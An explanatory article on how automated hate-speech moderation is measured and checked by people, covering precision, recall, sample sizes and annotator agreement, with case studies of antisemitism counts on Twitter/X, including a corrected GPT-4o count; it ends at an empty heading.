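# Human review of automated content moderation: when to check classifier output by hand, and how to train moderators to recognise coded hate

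## How automated moderation works and where people check it

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform leaves up, restricts or removes. Most large platforms forbid hate speech, which roughly means attacks on people for belonging to a protected group such as a religion or an ethnicity, and they enforce the ban with both software and staff. Software makes most of the decisions. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the European Union for rule violations of all kinds, and Social Media Today reports that 94.1% of those removals involved no human reviewer. The company had 3,738 moderators for the region. People can read only a small fraction of the posts such a system handles, so it matters a good deal which posts they read and what they want to learn from them.

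Automated moderation uses classifiers, which are programs that sort posts into categories such as hateful or not hateful, usually after learning from many examples that people have labelled. A large language model (LLM), the kind of general text model behind chatbots, can do the same job from written instructions. Both make mistakes, and neither can determine alone how many it makes, because a mistake here means a decision that differs from what a careful human reader would decide.

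### One post, from score to appeal

When a user comments under a news video in a way that some readers would find antisemitic, the platform may first compare the comment with material it has already removed. If the comment is a copy or near-copy, the system can remove it at once or send it to a person for confirmation. *Common Automation Models*, part of a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), calls this kind of matching similarity learning.

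A classifier gives each comment with new wording a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means greater confidence that the comment is hateful. A score of 0.91 can safely be read as a 91% chance of hate only if someone has compared the classifier's scores with human labels. Without that comparison, the scores can only be used to rank comments.

People set the rules for what happens next. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Such systems usually act when a score exceeds a set threshold. TSPA gives an example with two thresholds, in which the system automatically removes anything above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for a person to review. Under those settings, the comment at 0.91 goes to a moderator. A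 comment at 0.75 stays up, and nobody reviews it unless a user reports it.

Meta orders posts for human review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge take the unclear cases and, according to Meta's *How review teams work*, can pass the hardest ones on to specialists. Human review can take much longer than automated labelling. The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels as an open stream, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) used the 2025 stream to measure how long each label took to appear. The median was 5.5 seconds for pornography, which software labels, and 13 days for "intolerant", a label for discrimination against protected groups that people apply by hand.

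Users can then appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act gives them the right to contest a removal or a refusal to act on a post they reported. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions of all kinds through the platforms' own channels, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

This system can miss an unsafe post because the classifier's score is below the threshold or because no rule covers the category. Singh and colleagues collected 336 unlabelled Bluesky posts whose images closely resembled ones that Bluesky had labelled, and ran them through a copy of its automated rules. The rules flagged 47. Two annotators read the other 289 and judged 36 of them unsafe. In 22 of the 36, the classifier had detected the problem but scored it below the threshold. In the other 14, it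 gave high scores in categories for which Bluesky had written no rule, so a lower threshold would have helped only with the first 22.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

An invented example illustrates the standard measures. A platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are hateful. Its classifier flags 90% of the hateful posts and mistakenly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
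|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, is 90% (9,000 of 10,000). Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is about 31% (9,000 of 28,800). More than two in three flags are therefore wrong, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one in fifty harmless posts.

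The reason is the base rate, the share of hateful posts among all the posts examined. When harmless posts outnumber hateful ones 99 to 1, even a small error rate means that many harmless posts are wrongly flagged. At a base rate of 10%, the same classifier would have a precision of 83%. This matters when reading published test results, because researchers often gather test posts by keyword or from older collections, where hate is far more common than on a live platform. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateModerate*, cite an estimate of about 1% for online speech in general. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, found a lower rate. Their trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and on average across eight languages 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, the invented classifier's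 precision drops to about 12%.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.46. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two values, so flagging every post does not produce a high F1. F1 also gives both values equal weight, so a platform that worries more about wrongful removals than about missed hate, or the reverse, has reason to look at them separately.

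Accuracy, the share of all posts that a classifier sorts correctly, is close to useless for rare content. The classifier in the example is 97.9% accurate, which is lower than the 99% a program would score by never flagging anything. A European Commission regulation now requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 for user content and a recall of 0.0015, which at face value means that its systems caught fewer than two in every thousand violating items.

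Some reported recall figures may measure something else. TikTok's was 0.938, and Social Media Today gives 93.8% as the share of violating content that TikTok's automated systems acted on without human review. If TikTok counted only the violations it had found, the figure leaves out those that nobody found and is not recall in the sense used here. Meta's *How technology detects violations* says that, of the content Meta acts on, its technology finds more than 90% before anyone reports it. That percentage also leaves out posts that Meta never acted on.

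Lowering the threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless posts, which raises recall and lowers precision. Raising it does the opposite. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the languages they studied. They also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, which in their set-up returned a label for each tweet instead of a score. It reached high recall only with very low precision. Stronger models released since then may do better, though the base rate of hate is the same.

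### Four jobs for people

Meta has begun to give newer AI systems more enforcement work, but according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people still train the models, measure their performance and make the highest-impact decisions. A result from one of these tasks is often quoted as if it came from another.

Before a classifier screens any posts, it learns from examples supplied by annotators, the people who label posts for research or training. TSPA rates trained moderators as the most reliable source of labels because they know the policy best. It treats user reports as weaker, partly because some people file false reports to harass others. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, its moderators produce training labels as they review posts, by marking the policy behind each decision, and these marks go back into the algorithms. Training labels determine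 what the classifier will treat as hateful, but they are poor evidence of how well it performs in use, since it has already learned from them and they are seldom a random sample of the platform's posts. TSPA also warns of a feedback loop, in which a biased classifier sends more posts of one kind to reviewers and then learns from the extra labels.

In a sample check, people label a random sample of the classifier's output to measure its errors. The checker compares the machine's label with the human one, called the reference label. Of the four jobs, only this one estimates how often the classifier is wrong across the whole platform. The estimate still depends on the rulebook. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, points out that a platform's auditors share their rules, training and tools with the system they audit.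 If the rules are wrong, or the sample comes from the wrong pool of posts, the audit will not reveal it.

Case review is a human decision on one particular post, often after a flag, a report or an appeal. A moderator can look at the surrounding conversation and at who is speaking to whom, which can change the decision. When Singh and colleagues labelled Bluesky posts without seeing the surrounding thread, they agreed with the platform's label on 90.9% of posts that started a conversation but only 71.5% of replies. Case review cannot measure a platform's error rate, because the cases are not a random sample. Euronews (2026) reported that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the Digital Services Act, overturned the platform in 70% of the 1,400 cases in which it reviewed a decision to leave up reported hate speech. Because people had chosen to dispute those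 decisions, the figure does not show that platforms get 70% of all such decisions wrong.

Successful appeals do give a minimum error rate for removals. Agarwal and colleagues describe a platform that makes 1,000,000 removals and later reverses 47,000 of them on the original evidence. At least 4.7% of the removals were then wrong by the platform's own standard, even if the people who appealed were unusual. Some reversals may be goodwill gestures or rest on new evidence, which would lower this minimum. But if the platform had promised an error rate of no more than 3%, over a third of the reversals would have to be of this kind for it to have kept that promise. Confirmed user reports similarly give a minimum for the number of violations missed. Neither count gives a maximum, since a platform with few successful appeals may have made many errors that nobody appealed.

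Triage means sending moderators only the posts that the classifier is most likely to get wrong. The band between 0.8 and 0.99 in TSPA's example is a simple form of it. The best evidence for triage comes from Tonneau and colleagues, whose classifiers were bad at separating hateful from harmless tweets but good at ranking them. About half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. Combined with the base rate of 0.29%, this implies that roughly one tweet in 22 in that slice is hateful. Removing the slice automatically would therefore take down about 21 harmless tweets for every hateful one, but a moderator reading it would find hate far faster than by reading at random. Moderators who read only that slice would miss the other half of the hateful tweets, which have lower scores. The errors they find there also cannot be used to estimate errors elsewhere, because triage deliberately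 selects the hardest posts.

### How large a sample check has to be

To estimate a classifier's precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, a person reviews a random sample of flagged posts and counts the hateful ones. The standard formula for the sample size is n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e², where p is the share to be estimated, e is the margin of error and z is a constant, 1.96 for 95% confidence. The required sample is largest when p is one half. In that case, a margin of five percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 385 posts. This number barely depends on how many posts were flagged, so 385 is enough for 28,800 flagged posts or for 28 million. Halving the margin requires four times as many posts. Researchers can also use the labels from such a review to correct a classifier's count of hateful posts, by several statistical methods.

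Those 385 posts provide no information about recall. If the classifier in the example had missed 50,000 hateful posts instead of 1,000, recall would be 15%, but the classifier would still have flagged the same 28,800 posts. Someone who reads only flagged posts therefore cannot tell the two cases apart.

To find hateful posts that the classifier missed, a person has to read unflagged posts, nearly all of which are harmless. If a random sample of 300 contains no hate, the miss rate (here, the share of hateful posts among the unflagged) is probably below about 1%, because at a true rate of 1% the chance of drawing 300 clean posts is 0.99 to the power of 300, or roughly 5%. But 1% of the 971,200 unflagged posts would be about 9,700 misses, more than the 9,000 hateful posts that the classifier caught, so the clean sample is compatible with a recall of 48%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes a sample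 of about 3,000 posts with no hate.

Singh and colleagues did both kinds of check on Bluesky. Annotators reviewed 1,000 posts that the service had labelled as harmful and agreed with the label on 83.7%. The sample had about equal numbers from each of nine categories, so rare labels counted as much as common ones. Weighting the results by how often Bluesky applied each label raises the figure to about 95%, mostly because pornography is by far the most common label and all 111 sampled cases of it were correct. For "intolerant", the category closest to hate speech, the figure was 67%.

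To measure recall, Singh and colleagues read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 unsafe. Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27, a recall of 22%. With so few unsafe posts, this estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 41%), but even the top of the range is low. All six labelled posts carried labels that software applies. None of the 17 posts in categories that people handle had been labelled, which Singh and colleagues attribute to moderators seeing mainly what users report.

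### When annotators disagree

People assign the reference labels, and they disagree about what counts as hate. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often independent annotators give the same label. When one label is far more common than the other, raw percentages overstate agreement because annotators will often match by chance. Researchers usually correct for this, most often with Cohen's kappa.

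Suppose two annotators label the same 100 posts. Both call 10 posts hateful and 80 harmless. They disagree on the other 10, with each annotator calling a different five hateful. They therefore agree on 90% of the posts. Each has used the label "hateful" 15 times, so if they had assigned their labels at random, the probability of agreement would be 0.15 × 0.15 for "hateful" plus 0.85 × 0.85 for "harmless", or 0.745. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both had instead called 90 posts harmless and split on the same ten, they would never have agreed that a post was hateful. They would still have agreed on 90% of the posts, but kappa would have been slightly below zero.

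The Bluesky annotators agreed on 91.35% of posts, with a kappa of 0.80, in a set where unsafe posts were common. Agreement tends to be lower on hate speech alone. Zheng and colleagues had students check whether hateful examples matched particular items among Facebook's 41 hate speech guidelines. Their agreement was 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle more than two annotators. It was 0.81 on whether harmless examples were relevant to a guideline. So a written policy does not remove the disagreement, and a classifier's label that differs from one annotator's may match another's.

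High agreement is no proof of correct labels either. Two annotators who both miss the meaning of a post will agree about it perfectly.

### Coded hate and counter-speech

This is most likely to happen with coded hate, which is expressed through words, numbers, symbols or allusions whose meaning insiders know. For example, white supremacists use "1488" to recognise one another. According to *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation*, an article in The Conversation by researchers at American University, 14 refers to a 14-word slogan of the white supremacist David Lane, and 88 stands for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet.

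A classifier trained mainly on slurs and open abuse is likely to give a low score to a post whose only hateful content is "1488". A rule that flags every "1488" would catch the post, but it would also flag order numbers and references to the year 1488. Ordinary words can be ambiguous in the same way. "Globalist" can describe someone who favours international policy-making, or it can be a way of saying that Jews secretly run the world, and the meaning is not clear from the word alone. Coded hate therefore mostly lowers recall, and the missed posts are hard to detect. A post with a low score never enters the human queue, so moderators find it only if a user reports it or a random check of unflagged posts includes it, and then only if the person reading knows the code.

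Classifiers also make the opposite error and flag counter-speech, which quotes or mentions hate in order to oppose it. An invented example is "My grandmother heard 'Jews are vermin' on the radio as a girl. Don't let it come back." A classifier that gives the hateful phrase more weight than the sentences around it will flag this post. Tonneau and colleagues found tweets that quoted or mentioned hate among the false flags with the highest scores. A moderator who reads the whole post will usually recognise counter-speech at once, but under two thresholds like TSPA's, the system removes a post that scores above 0.99 before any moderator reads it. TSPA notes that groups who are frequent targets of hate are also more likely to write about it, so they lose more of their posts to the classifier's mistakes.

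## Antisemitism on Twitter after Musk's takeover, counted by classifier and by hand

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, on 27 October 2022. Within weeks more than half of its staff had left, including many who enforced the rules on hate speech, and Musk was letting banned users back. Several groups tried to measure whether antisemitism on the platform had risen. Most reported an increase, but they counted different things and differed widely in how much they had people read posts by hand.

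Other events in the same month make it difficult to compare antisemitism on Twitter before and after the takeover. On 7 and 8 October the rapper Ye, formerly Kanye West, posted threats against Jews. On 16 October Donald Trump complained that American Jews did not appreciate him enough. On the day of the takeover, the basketball player Kyrie Irving shared a link to an antisemitic film. All three set off long arguments on Twitter, in which many people condemned antisemitism and some posted antisemitic remarks themselves.

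### Counting words

Some of the first figures were word counts. *Hate Speech's Rise on Twitter Is Unprecedented, Researchers Find* (Frenkel and Conger, 2022) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that slurs against Black Americans had tripled, from 1,282 a day to 3,876. Such a count includes posts by people who object to a slur as well as posts by people who use it.

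*Conversations About Jews on Twitter* shows how badly counting a slur can mislead. Jikeli and Soemer, of Indiana University, collected every tweet from January to early November 2022 that contained a well-known slur for Jews. The median was 8.5 tweets a day. On 24 October there were 1,047, and anyone tracking the word would have reported a huge rise in abuse. But 1,034 of them were retweets of a single complaint, in which a Jewish woman asked Twitter's safety team why another user could have the slur in a username, leaving 13 tweets that might have been abuse.

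The choice of baseline can also reverse the result of a word count. *Hate Speech on Elon Musk’s Twitter*, by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, counts 29,427 tweets with antisemitic terms in the week of 31 October. It reports a 52% rise from the peak before the takeover, which it takes to be a week in August with 19,343 such tweets. But the week of 10 October, when users were protesting against Ye's posts, had 36,840, and the count for the week of 31 October was 20% lower than that.

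Digital Planet's researchers also read the 20 most retweeted posts from each period. They judged 2 antisemitic before the takeover and 8 after it. This is better evidence than the word count because it separates abuse from protest. However, the most retweeted posts are not a random sample, and the earlier 20 came from eight months while the later 20 came from about one.

### The ISD and CASM classifier

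The largest count came from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, and CASM Technology, a company that researches online hate and disinformation. *Antisemitism on Twitter Before and After Elon Musk's Acquisition* (Miller, Weir and colleagues, 2023) found 325,739 antisemitic tweets in English between June 2022 and February 2023. The weekly average rose from 6,204 before the takeover to 12,762 after it, an increase of 106%.

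The lead author explains the method for a general audience in *Antisemitic speech on Twitter surged 105% after Elon Musk took over* (Miller, 2023). The team gathered over a million tweets that contained at least one of 119 words, phrases and slurs related to antisemitism. It ran them through 22 published hate speech classifiers and used a further layer of machine learning to find which combinations of their outputs gave the correct answer. The system labelled a tweet "plausibly antisemitic" if at least one reasonable reading fell under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) working definition of antisemitism, which comes with eleven examples. The team deliberately set a low threshold because much antisemitism is ambiguous.

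The researchers then read a subset of the tweets by hand. Lima (2023), in the Washington Post article *Antisemitic tweets soared on Twitter after Musk took over, study finds*, reports that the classifier matched their reading with 76% accuracy, and Miller gives about 75%. Neither figure is reported as a precision, the share of the 325,739 flagged tweets that were antisemitic. Suppose the subset was drawn at random from a million tweets. An accuracy of 76% would then mean 240,000 wrong labels, and the precision could be anywhere from 26%, if every error was a false alarm, to 100%, if every error was a miss. If the subset contained only flagged tweets, the precision would be 76%.

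An imperfect classifier can still measure a trend if its errors stay in proportion, but in October 2022 there was good reason to doubt that they would. In an invented pool of 10,000 tweets, 1,000 are antisemitic. A classifier that flags 75% of the antisemitic tweets and 25% of the others flags 750 plus 2,250, or 3,000 in total. If a celebrity then says something hateful and users post 12,000 tweets condemning it, the classifier flags 3,000 of those too. Its count doubles with no new antisemitic tweets, even though its accuracy is still 75%.

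Misclassifying counter-speech of this kind was a known weakness. Jikeli (2023), in *Proof That Antisemitism Is Up on Twitter and Other Social Media Platforms*, gave ChatGPT a post complaining about antisemitic tropes on Fox News. That spring's version identified the tropes correctly but labelled the complaint itself antisemitic.

Deleted tweets are a second source of error. The team began collecting in early December 2022, so a tweet from June could have been deleted at any time in the previous six months or so, while a tweet from late November had been up for only days. The study therefore counted only tweets that were still online, and that number depends on moderation as well as on what people post. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, told Frenkel and Conger that Twitter used to act on 60% of the tweets it reported and now acted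 on 30%. If those rates had applied to all antisemitic tweets and action had always meant removal, the share left online would have risen from 40% to 70%. The count would then have grown by 75% even if people had posted the same tweets as before. The true effect was probably much smaller, since the ADL reported only a fraction of such tweets.

ISD's *Understanding antisemitism on Twitter after Musk* (2023) reports that 12% of the antisemitic tweets from after the takeover became unavailable after they were collected, compared with 6% of those from before it. The report suggests that Twitter may have been removing a larger proportion, but the gap might have appeared even if its policy hadn't changed. The older tweets had already been online for months when the team collected them, while the newer ones were still at the age when users delete tweets or moderators remove them.

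Some of ISD's evidence is harder to attribute to error. In the ten days after the takeover, people opened 3,855 accounts that went on to post at least one tweet flagged as antisemitic, more than triple the earlier rate. Analysts who looked at these accounts found open racism in many of them. The higher weekly totals also lasted into February, long after the arguments of October. But the new accounts explain little of the overall rise, because they made up under 3% of the 146,516 accounts in the data.

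### Reading a hundred tweets

Jikeli and Soemer counted by hand instead. They drew a random sample of 100 from the 98,222 tweets containing the word "Jews" on 30 October 2022, the day such tweets first peaked after the takeover. Each labelled the whole sample separately under the IHRA definition, and they then discussed the tweets on which they differed. They read the tweets live on Twitter, where they could see the thread, images and links.

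Eighteen of the 100 were antisemitic, and more than half criticised antisemitism. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the antisemitic share is wide, from about 12% to 27% (Wilson method). Three of the 18 were counted as antisemitic because they denied Jews a right to self-determination. Without that part of the IHRA definition, the count would be 15.

The same laboratory had labelled representative samples from earlier years. Among tweets with the word "Jews", it found that 6.9% were antisemitic in 2019, 10.7% in 2020 and 8.6% in 2021. All three figures are below the interval for 30 October, though the 2020 figure is only just below it, so the share that day was very probably higher than in an average year.

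But Jikeli and Soemer chose 30 October because it was a peak, and peaks tend to follow scandals. Jikeli later said that the antisemitic share ranged from roughly 6% to 20% in different periods and was highest in May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas. Twitter had therefore seen shares like that of 30 October well before Musk owned it. A few popular posts also had a large effect on the day's share. Jikeli and Soemer judged four of the day's 20 most retweeted posts to be antisemitic or probably so, and together these had 4,773 retweets, almost 5% of everything posted that day with the word "Jews".

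The ADL used a larger hand-labelled sample over a longer period. Its staff annotated 1,100 tweets from the two weeks before and the two weeks after the takeover, and found 264 (24%) to be anti-Jewish. The ADL reported a 61.3% increase in antisemitic tweets mentioning "Jews" or "Judaism". If that figure compares the 264 tweets by period, about 101 came from before the takeover and 163 from after, and sampling error alone means the true increase could be anywhere from about 26% to 107%.

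The ADL's 24% also cannot be compared directly with Indiana's 18%, because the ADL left out retweets, as NY1's *Groups' data shows hate speech on rise on Musk's Twitter* (2022) notes. Most of the popular retweets that autumn condemned antisemitism, so leaving them out raises the antisemitic share.

### Volume and share

ISD and the ADL reported a change in the number of antisemitic tweets, while Jikeli and Soemer estimated the share of tweets about Jews that were antisemitic. The number matters for knowing how much hate is on the platform. The share is more useful for judging whether conversation about Jews has become more hostile, and it can stay flat or fall while the number rises sharply.

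The average daily number of tweets containing "Jews" more than doubled, from 23,508 between January and September 2022 to 55,862 between 1 October and 6 November. The table multiplies these daily averages by a share. The first two rows use the 2021 share for illustration, because nobody measured the share for them.

| Period in 2022 | Tweets with "Jews" per day | Antisemitic share | Antisemitic tweets per day |
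|---|---|---|---|
| January to September | 23,508 | 8.6% (assumed) | about 2,000 |
| 1 October to 6 November | 55,862 | 8.6% (assumed) | about 4,800 |
| 30 October | 98,222 | 18% (sample) | about 17,700 |

Between the first two rows, the volume more than doubles while the share stays the same. If the number of antisemitic tweets had stayed level that autumn, the share would have fallen by 58%. The samples read by hand show no sign of such a fall, so the number of antisemitic tweets almost certainly rose.

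The three teams therefore do not conflict on the direction of change, but their estimates of the level are much further apart. The estimate of 17,700 antisemitic tweets for a single day is larger than ISD's average of 12,762 for a whole week, and even the bottom of its confidence interval is about 11,500. The main reason is probably that the teams searched different pools of tweets. ISD and CASM examined just over a million tweets from more than eight months, while Jikeli and Soemer found 2.1 million containing "Jews" in 37 days, retweets included. ISD's pool must have left out most tweets containing that word. Its weekly figure is best read as an index of certain kinds of antisemitic tweet, because it is far too low to be a total for Twitter.

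The hand samples also have gaps. A search for "Jews" misses attacks on "globalists" or on the investor George Soros, who appeared in the ISD data over 19,000 times. A sample of 100 tweets from one day cannot establish a trend, and Jikeli and Soemer wrote that it was unclear whether antisemitic content had increased significantly with the change of ownership. Daily tweets about Jews had jumped after Ye's posts, almost three weeks before the takeover, and did not peak on the day of the takeover or the day after. They returned to the subject in a 2023 journal article, *The value of manual annotation in assessing trends of hate speech*, whose subtitle still phrases the rise as a question.

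### Twitter's reply

Musk denied that hate speech had increased, citing a different measure. In November 2022 he tweeted a graph on which "hate speech impressions", the number of times people saw hateful tweets, had dropped by a third. In December he put them at under 0.1% of what users saw. He published neither the data nor the method. When The Washington Post asked Twitter about the ISD study in March 2023, the press office replied with a poop emoji, its automatic response to journalists at the time.

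Impressions are worth measuring because a tweet that nobody sees does less harm, and they could have fallen even as the number of hateful tweets rose. Outsiders had no view counts from before the takeover, so they used likes and retweets instead. In the ISD data, the average antisemitic tweet received 6.4 likes before the takeover and 6 after. Multiplying these averages by the weekly number of tweets gives about 40,000 likes a week before and 77,000 after. The audience for these tweets therefore grew, unless people had started liking a much larger share of the tweets they saw.

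### Later work on the same months

The most careful follow-up, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), covered hate speech in general. Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues collected tweets containing any of 49 hateful terms during random five-minute intervals, then kept only those rated toxic by Perspective, Google's tool for scoring rude or abusive language. To check whether people were just tweeting more, they also counted tweets containing the word "thing" as a baseline. Hateful tweets rose sharply after the purchase, but the baseline did not.

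Two years later, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, extended the data to June 2023. The weekly number of hateful posts was 50% higher after the purchase than before, while posts in general rose by 8%. The earlier study had found an increase of about 100%. In the later paper, they attribute the difference mostly to removing one common insult from the list of terms, and to the high level of hate in the weeks just before the purchase.

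To check the filter, this team also read 100 random posts that contained a listed term and found 44 clearly harmful. In another 100 sampled after the Perspective filter was applied, 91 were clearly harmful. The remaining errors were mostly counter-speech, pornographic posts and slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed. A plain count of slurs, like those in the newspapers in 2022, may therefore consist largely of posts that are not attacks. At 91% precision, however, errors cannot account for the increase, since more than 20% would remain even if every false positive had been posted after the purchase.

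The study provides less evidence about antisemitism because antisemitic slurs were too rare in its data to compare separately. Hateful posts in its data began to rise shortly before Musk took over, so changes he made as owner cannot have started the increase. Researchers had already told Frenkel and Conger in 2022 that the increase began before he loosened the content rules. Loose enforcement may have helped keep the level high afterwards, but none of these studies could test that.

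ISD has since reported fuller checks of its tools. In a newer project, it coded a random sample of posts by hand and reported a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.85 for a classifier built on the language model Claude Haiku. For the Twitter study, the most useful check would have been to review two samples of flagged tweets by hand, one from before the takeover and one from after. About 385 tweets from each period would have been enough to estimate each precision to within five percentage points and tell whether a surge of counter-speech had inflated the second count. A later study of antisemitic posts on X corrected its automated count using its own hand-coded sample.

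## A language model's count of antisemitic posts on X, corrected with its own manual sample

In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which had counted slurs on Twitter in 2022, published a larger count than ISD's. Its partner was the Jewish Council for Public Affairs (JCPA), which brings together American Jewish organisations. The two groups used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to sort more than a million posts from X. CCDH and JCPA's *A Home for Hate* (2025) reports 679,584 antisemitic posts between 1 February 2024 and 31 January 2025. The groups also checked 5,000 posts by hand, but used the results mainly to describe the model's accuracy. They took only 24 posts off the total, after separate checks. They published enough detail to correct the total using the hand-checked sample, which raises it to roughly 767,000.

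The researchers began with six categories of antisemitism that they judged likely to break X's rules, and wrote a search query for each. Most queries match posts in which a term for Jews appears near a word from a second list, such as "control" or "bank". The terms for Jews include slurs, deliberate misspellings and triple parentheses, which antisemites put around a name or pronoun to mark someone as Jewish. The queries found 3,951,874 posts in English. To save money, they dropped reposts and quote posts, which left 1,147,914.

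GPT-4o then put each post into one of the six categories or into "Other". The prompt described the categories, gave examples, and instructed the model to work through each post in steps (chain-of-thought prompting). The model had to consider tone, negation and coded language, and discard posts that were sarcastic, ambiguous or quoting someone else. In its Twitter study, ISD had instead counted posts with even one plausible antisemitic reading. Discarding doubtful posts should produce fewer false alarms and more misses, and the manual check found many misses.

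"Other" covers both harmless posts and antisemitic posts that fit none of the six categories. From here on, "antisemitic" refers only to posts that fit one of the six.

### The check of 5,000 posts

The researchers had already labelled 3,630 posts to develop the prompt. After GPT-4o sorted the whole collection, they drew a new random sample of 5,000. Two researchers labelled each post without seeing each other's answers, and a team of three discussed any disagreements until they agreed.

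CCDH and JCPA don't say whether the researchers could see GPT-4o's label. If they could, they may sometimes have deferred to it, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used a human audit of 1,000 publications to correct AI-generated counts for 19,405, and hid the AI's labels and reasons from the reviewer.

The table shows how many posts GPT-4o put in each category, and how it did in the check.

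| GPT-4o's label | Posts in the collection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish control conspiracies | 202,667 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Jewish satanic conspiracies | 154,101 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Holocaust denial or distortion | 43,547 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Character attacks | 187,912 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Dehumanisation | 70,599 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Violent speech | 20,758 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Other | 468,330 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

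The sample contained about 700 posts from each of these seven groups, which differ greatly in size, so the researchers read about one in 29 of the posts labelled as violent speech and one in 674 of those labelled "Other". This is a sensible way to measure precision in a small category, since a proportional sample would have included only about 90 posts labelled as violent. But averages over the 5,000 posts do not describe the whole collection, because the sample overrepresents the small groups.

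Precision within a category is unaffected, because it depends only on the posts the model gave that label, but recall can be far off. A recall of 0.98 for violent speech means that GPT-4o gave about 12 of the sample's violent posts a different label. If all 12 were in "Other", each would represent 674 posts in the collection. The model would then have missed about 8,000 violent posts and found about 17,000, for a recall of about 68%.

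In a note at the front of the report, CCDH and JCPA write that the AI analysis is "85% accurate" and explain that this is an F1 score of 0.85, averaged over the seven groups. Elsewhere they write that the model matched the researchers' labels 85% of the time, which is a different measure. The published shares of disagreement don't fit that statement. False positives were 4.96%, posts in the wrong category 9.86% and false negatives 3.76%, a total of 18.6%, so only 81.4% of labels matched.

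The published figure for wrong categories, 9.86%, probably includes the false negatives (3.76%), which are then counted twice. The precision figures imply that about 553 of the flagged posts had the wrong label. Subtracting the 248 false positives leaves about 305 antisemitic posts in the wrong antisemitic category. That is 6.1% of the sample, which equals 9.86% minus 3.76%. If the false negatives are counted only once, total disagreement is about 14.8%, and the 85% match is correct.

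Neither version of the 85% gives the error in the headline count of 679,584, so subtracting 15% to get about 578,000 antisemitic posts would not correct it. A post that moves from "dehumanisation" to "character attacks" is still antisemitic and stays in the count, and a post the model missed should be added.

### Correcting the total

The correction needs only two groups of posts, those that GPT-4o flagged as antisemitic and those it put in "Other". The researchers found that 248 of the 4,305 flagged posts they checked (5.8%) were not antisemitic, while 188 of the 695 unflagged posts they checked (27%) were antisemitic.

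| GPT-4o's decision | Posts in the collection | Posts checked | Antisemitic, per researchers | Share | Estimated antisemitic posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 679,584 | 4,305 | 4,057 | 94.2% | 640,400 |
| Not flagged | 468,330 | 695 | 188 | 27.1% | 126,700 |
| Total | 1,147,914 | 5,000 | 4,245 | | 767,100 |

The corrected count should exclude about 39,000 flagged posts and include about 127,000 unflagged ones, which raises the total by about 88,000, or 13%.

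Statisticians call this a stratified estimate. The estimated number of antisemitic posts is T = N₁ × p₁ + N₂ × p₂, where N is the number of posts in each group of the collection and p is the share that people judged antisemitic in the sample from that group. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for any number of groups. Each group is weighted by its size in the collection, even if the checkers sampled some groups much more heavily than others.

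In the sample as a whole, 84.9% of posts were antisemitic. Applying that share to the collection gives 975,000 antisemitic posts, which is far too high because flagged posts make up 86% of the sample but only 59% of the collection. Checking only flagged posts gives 640,000, which is too low because it removes the false positives without adding the antisemitic posts the model missed.

Another standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, is even less accurate if its inputs come from this sample without weighting. It estimates the true share as (m − f) ÷ (r − f), where m is the share of posts that the model flagged, r is its recall and f is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flagged. In the unweighted sample, r is 95.6% and f is 32.8%, and the formula gives about 482,000 posts. After weighting each group by its real size, r is 83.5% and f is 10.3%, and the result is 767,000 again.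 *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses this formula when the model raises too many false alarms to ignore. The system avoids the weighting problem by estimating r and f on posts drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample.

#### How firm is 767,000?

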